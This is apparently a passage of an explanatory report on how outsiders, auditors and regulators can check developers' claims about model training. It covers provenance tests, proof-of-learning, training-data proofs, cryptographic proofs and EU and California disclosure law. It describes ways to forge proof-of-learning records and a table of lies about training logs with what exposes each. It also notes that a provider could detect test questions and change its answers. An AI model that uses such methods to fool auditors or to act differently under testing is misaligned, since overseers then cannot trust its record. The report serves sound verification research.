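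All these versions require the parent's training data in the order it was used, which few companies publish. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method, needs the parent's token probabilities instead. However, it assumes that the suspect's provider doesn't detect the test questions and change its answers to them, and a provider with something to hide has good reason to do so.

These tests check whether a model was built from another model's weights. DeepSeek's accusers allege that it trained its own network on other models' answers, which the tests don't check. They also don't reveal what rewards a developer used, so they could show that a company lied about its base model but not that it lied about RLHF.

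### With weights

If a developer releases both the base model and the trained one, outsiders can give each many attempts at the same problems, swap tokens between their outputs, and compare their weights. Most of the evidence on whether RLVR creates new abilities comes from these methods.

Comparing a model's weights before and after training can show where the change lies. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the difference between base and trained weights in eight models into separate directions, ordered by size. Keeping only the largest direction recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that the weight changes from reinforcement learning can't be reduced to a few simple patterns. The two results are compatible, because a change can have many directions of which only one matters much for test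 scores, but neither result identifies the reward used in training.

A model's weights can also provide evidence about which problems a developer used. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) assumes that a developer took a public base model, trained it with RLVR on private problems and released the result. The auditor uses the released model's token probabilities to judge whether a given problem was used in training. Problems that the base model already handled well leave a weak trace, so the audit can easily miss them. The approach suits RLVR because anyone can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, whereas an auditor of RLHF would usually lack the reward model.

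Fully open releases allow the most thorough checks. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. For Tülu 3, a set of post-training recipes, it released checkpoints from after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, so anyone with enough computing power can measure what each stage added. But the preference stage used DPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF in the narrow sense.

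### With computing power

An outsider can also follow a published training recipe and see whether it works, much as the Open-Reasoner-Zero team did after R1-Zero's release. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone at $202,000, which gives an idea of what a full-scale attempt would cost.

A successful replication shows that the recipe can produce the ability, but not that the developer used only that recipe. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the developer may not have reported an important setting or may have started from a better base model. Replications should use more than one family of models, since Qwen and Llama responded so differently to random rewards.

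### Proof-of-learning

A developer can make its account of training easier to check by keeping a record that others can partly repeat. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) examine one such scheme, which several of them had helped to invent. It was originally meant to let a developer prove that it had trained a model rather than stolen it.

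1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the data used at each step, signatures of that data and the training settings.
2. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the next k steps with the same data and compares the result with the next saved version.
3. Because hardware introduces small random errors, the verifier accepts any result within a tolerance δ. The tolerance has to be larger than those errors but much smaller than the difference between two separate training runs.
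4. To save computing power, the verifier repeats only the steps with the largest weight changes, on the theory that a forged record will contain suspicious jumps.

The inventors had argued that forging a record would take as much computation as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes forgeries that take less. In one, a thief invents a starting point and constructs a path from it to the stolen weights in steps smaller than δ. The thief then alters the training data so that the weights barely change when the verifier repeats a step. The result is therefore close to the next point on the path, and the verifier accepts it.

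Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only with lenient settings, such as 100 steps between saved versions and a tolerance of 10%, so a verifier could defeat it by checking shorter stretches. They then built attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. One exploits the fourth step of the scheme, where the verifier checks the largest changes. The forger makes those changes genuine, and the verifier never checks the false ones. The team concluded that a provably secure version requires a better theory of how neural networks train.

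### Proof of training data

A developer that lies about how it trained its own model is harder to catch than someone who has stolen one, because the developer has a real training record to edit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines the task as confirming that a developer has reported the original record, including its settings, and suggests making the developer commit to parts of it in advance. The simplest lie is to present the finished weights as the starting weights and claim that no training took place.

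Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to rule out such lies.

1. Before training, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of every training example. It combines these into a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example would change the whole order, so the developer can't design false data afterwards to fit the finished model.
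2. The developer trains the model and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and saved checkpoints.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that the model had supposedly just seen.
4. The verifier retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the results.

The third step uses a simple measure:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training example

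Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation is the loss on unseen text minus the loss on an example, so losses of 3.0 and 2.9 give a memorisation of 0.1. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example and then slowly fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Checking 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, not counting any retraining.

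They also simulated several kinds of lie.

| Lie | What exposes it | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the records of two training runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join | Possibly combinations of several tricks |
| Filling the gap with invented checkpoints | No memory of the data they supposedly followed | Invented checkpoints that the developer also trains on the claimed data, though this may leave a jump in the weights |
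| Claiming data that the model never saw | Too many examples with low memorisation | Very small omissions |
| Hiding extra data | A jump in the weights, confirmed by retraining | Modest additions in a few places |

Choi and colleagues state that the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training and the developer can't fingerprint answers that don't exist yet. The protocol could therefore help verify pretraining and SFT, but not the RLHF and RLVR stages that people disagree about.

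### Signed records and cryptographic proofs

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a newer scheme that builds the record during training. A program alongside the training code signs an entry for every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimiser's internal state, and is linked to the entry before it. The program also repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether they follow the declared procedure.

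Repeating 1% of updates is enough to catch sustained cheating. If a developer falsifies 100 updates, the chance that the program repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and for 460 false updates it is about 99%. Liu and Sharma tested the system on pretraining runs of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

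The practical version depends on a deliberately scrambled program that the developer runs. It assumes, without a mathematical guarantee, that the developer can't imitate or modify this program. In principle, the system can cover any self-contained update rule, which might include the update step in RLHF. But the rewards would enter as data, and the record wouldn't show where they came from.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a particular reward model gave a particular answer its score, without revealing the model's weights. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof takes 50 to 206 seconds and checking one takes 2 to 5 seconds. Even at 50 seconds per proof, proving the score of one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would take about 18 days on one machine. The team suggests using the method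 for audits after the fact.

The proof has to use whole-number arithmetic, which makes this version of the reward model give a different result from the ordinary one on 1% to 6.5% of comparisons. The proof also starts after software has converted the text to numbers, so an auditor has to check that conversion separately. It shows only that the stated model produced the score. Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that the reward model is unbiased or well trained, and the proof doesn't show whether people or another AI made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

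Zero-knowledge proofs let someone verify a calculation without seeing the private numbers in it. A developer could in theory prove a whole training run this way, but it would be prohibitively expensive. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run, which cost $202,000, would cost about $200 million.

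Xia and colleagues also describe methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. Secure hardware can certify a calculation with little extra computation, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several parties can repeat the calculation and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

Confidentiality is also an obstacle. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data and the weights but not the training procedure, because a verifier has to know which procedure the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret. A company that keeps its rewards confidential would have to reveal them to use such a proof.

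### With access inside the company

For a closed commercial model, someone who can read the training code and logs has by far the best chance of checking a claim about rewards. They could see which reward functions ran at each stage, what information went into them, and which models wrote the SFT examples. The source of the SFT examples matters because, as Redwood Research points out, OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so effects of RLHF could reach a model whose own training included no RLHF.

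In its review of the accidentally graded chains of thought, Redwood Research asked OpenAI for the average difference between the rewards that graders gave with and without access to the chain of thought, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A reviewer could measure the effect of human preferences on the reward in the same way, by scoring a sample of answers with and without the preference model. If removing the preference model changed the reward by 0.05 on average and the standard deviation was 0.5, the ratio would be 10%. To judge the effect of a low ratio, the reviewer would also need to know how much training there was, a figure OpenAI withheld.

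The result of an outside review depends on how much the reviewer trusts the company. Redwood describes three ways a reviewer can treat missing information: assume it would support the company, draw conclusions only from the evidence provided, or assume the company left out whatever looked bad. OpenAI's case looked very reasonable under the first approach and unconvincing under the third.

Embedded reviewers, who work inside a company over a longer period, could reduce this dependence. They could choose which logs to open and watch a training run as it happened, whereas a visiting reviewer sees mostly what the company has selected. They could still miss a mistake that the company's staff missed. If a confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing their evidence, the public would have to trust them instead of the developer.

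### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement for describing training methods. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. An honest description of what the model optimises for should reveal whether human preferences were part of the reward. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard form for this information.

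The public doesn't see this documentation. Developers have to give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials have to protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but it covers data and not rewards. Models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

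Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying misleading information. These powers give developers a strong reason to describe their training accurately to the Commission, but not to explain it to anyone else.

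California requires developers to publish more, but on other subjects. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. These documents focus on catastrophic risks and don't have to include the rewards used in training. A separate law requires developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they used synthetic data.

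Companies have been voluntarily disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed what the company disclosed.

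### A worked example

Suppose a developer says, "This model's reasoning does not come from RLHF." The statement is too vague to test until the developer names an ability and the conditions for measuring it. The developer could say instead that the model's score on 500 recent competition problems, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, would fall by no more than 2 points if RLHF had been left out. Even 500 problems are barely enough to test this, because a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 2 points. The developer would therefore need to compare results problem by problem and average several attempts at each one.

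This version of the statement means that RLHF did not produce the ability. People may also take it to mean that another kind of reinforcement learning did, or that no post-training creates abilities at all. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who could obtain it today |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scores just before and after RLHF; a matching training run without RLHF; records of which models wrote the SFT examples | The developer, and reviewers to whom it gives checkpoints, records and computing power |
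| B | Scores before and after RLVR; the reward code; a matching run with random rewards | The developer and its reviewers; outsiders can run similar experiments on open base models |
| C | Many attempts by the base and trained models, with good prompts, on problems published after pretraining | Anyone with both sets of weights and enough computing power; for a closed model, only the developer and its reviewers |

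Suppose a model scores 55% after SFT, 65% after RLHF and 72% after RLVR, while a second run that goes straight from SFT to RLVR reaches 71%. In the first run, 10 of the 17 points gained came during RLHF, but the second run shows that RLVR can supply nearly all of them without it. A therefore holds for the finished model. If the second run had stopped at 63%, A would be false for a substantial part of the ability.

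The second run also supports B, because RLVR raised the score by 16 points without RLHF. A run with random rewards would provide a further check. If it reached 69%, most of the gain wouldn't depend on rewarding correct answers, and B would need a different explanation.

To check C, suppose the base model solves 90% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model solves the same ones. Then RLVR has made the model more reliable without extending what it can solve in 256 attempts. But if the trained model also regularly solves harder problems that the base model fails 10,000 times in a row, C is false for practical purposes. A can be true in both cases, so a developer can't establish C by showing A.

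The public has GPT-5.4 Thinking's system card and answers, which aren't enough to test any of the three claims. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for a description of the training stages and their objectives. This description should show whether RLHF was among them, but not how well the model would reason without it. OpenAI could provide much better evidence without releasing any weights, by publishing the model's scores after each stage and the results of a smaller training run that left out RLHF.
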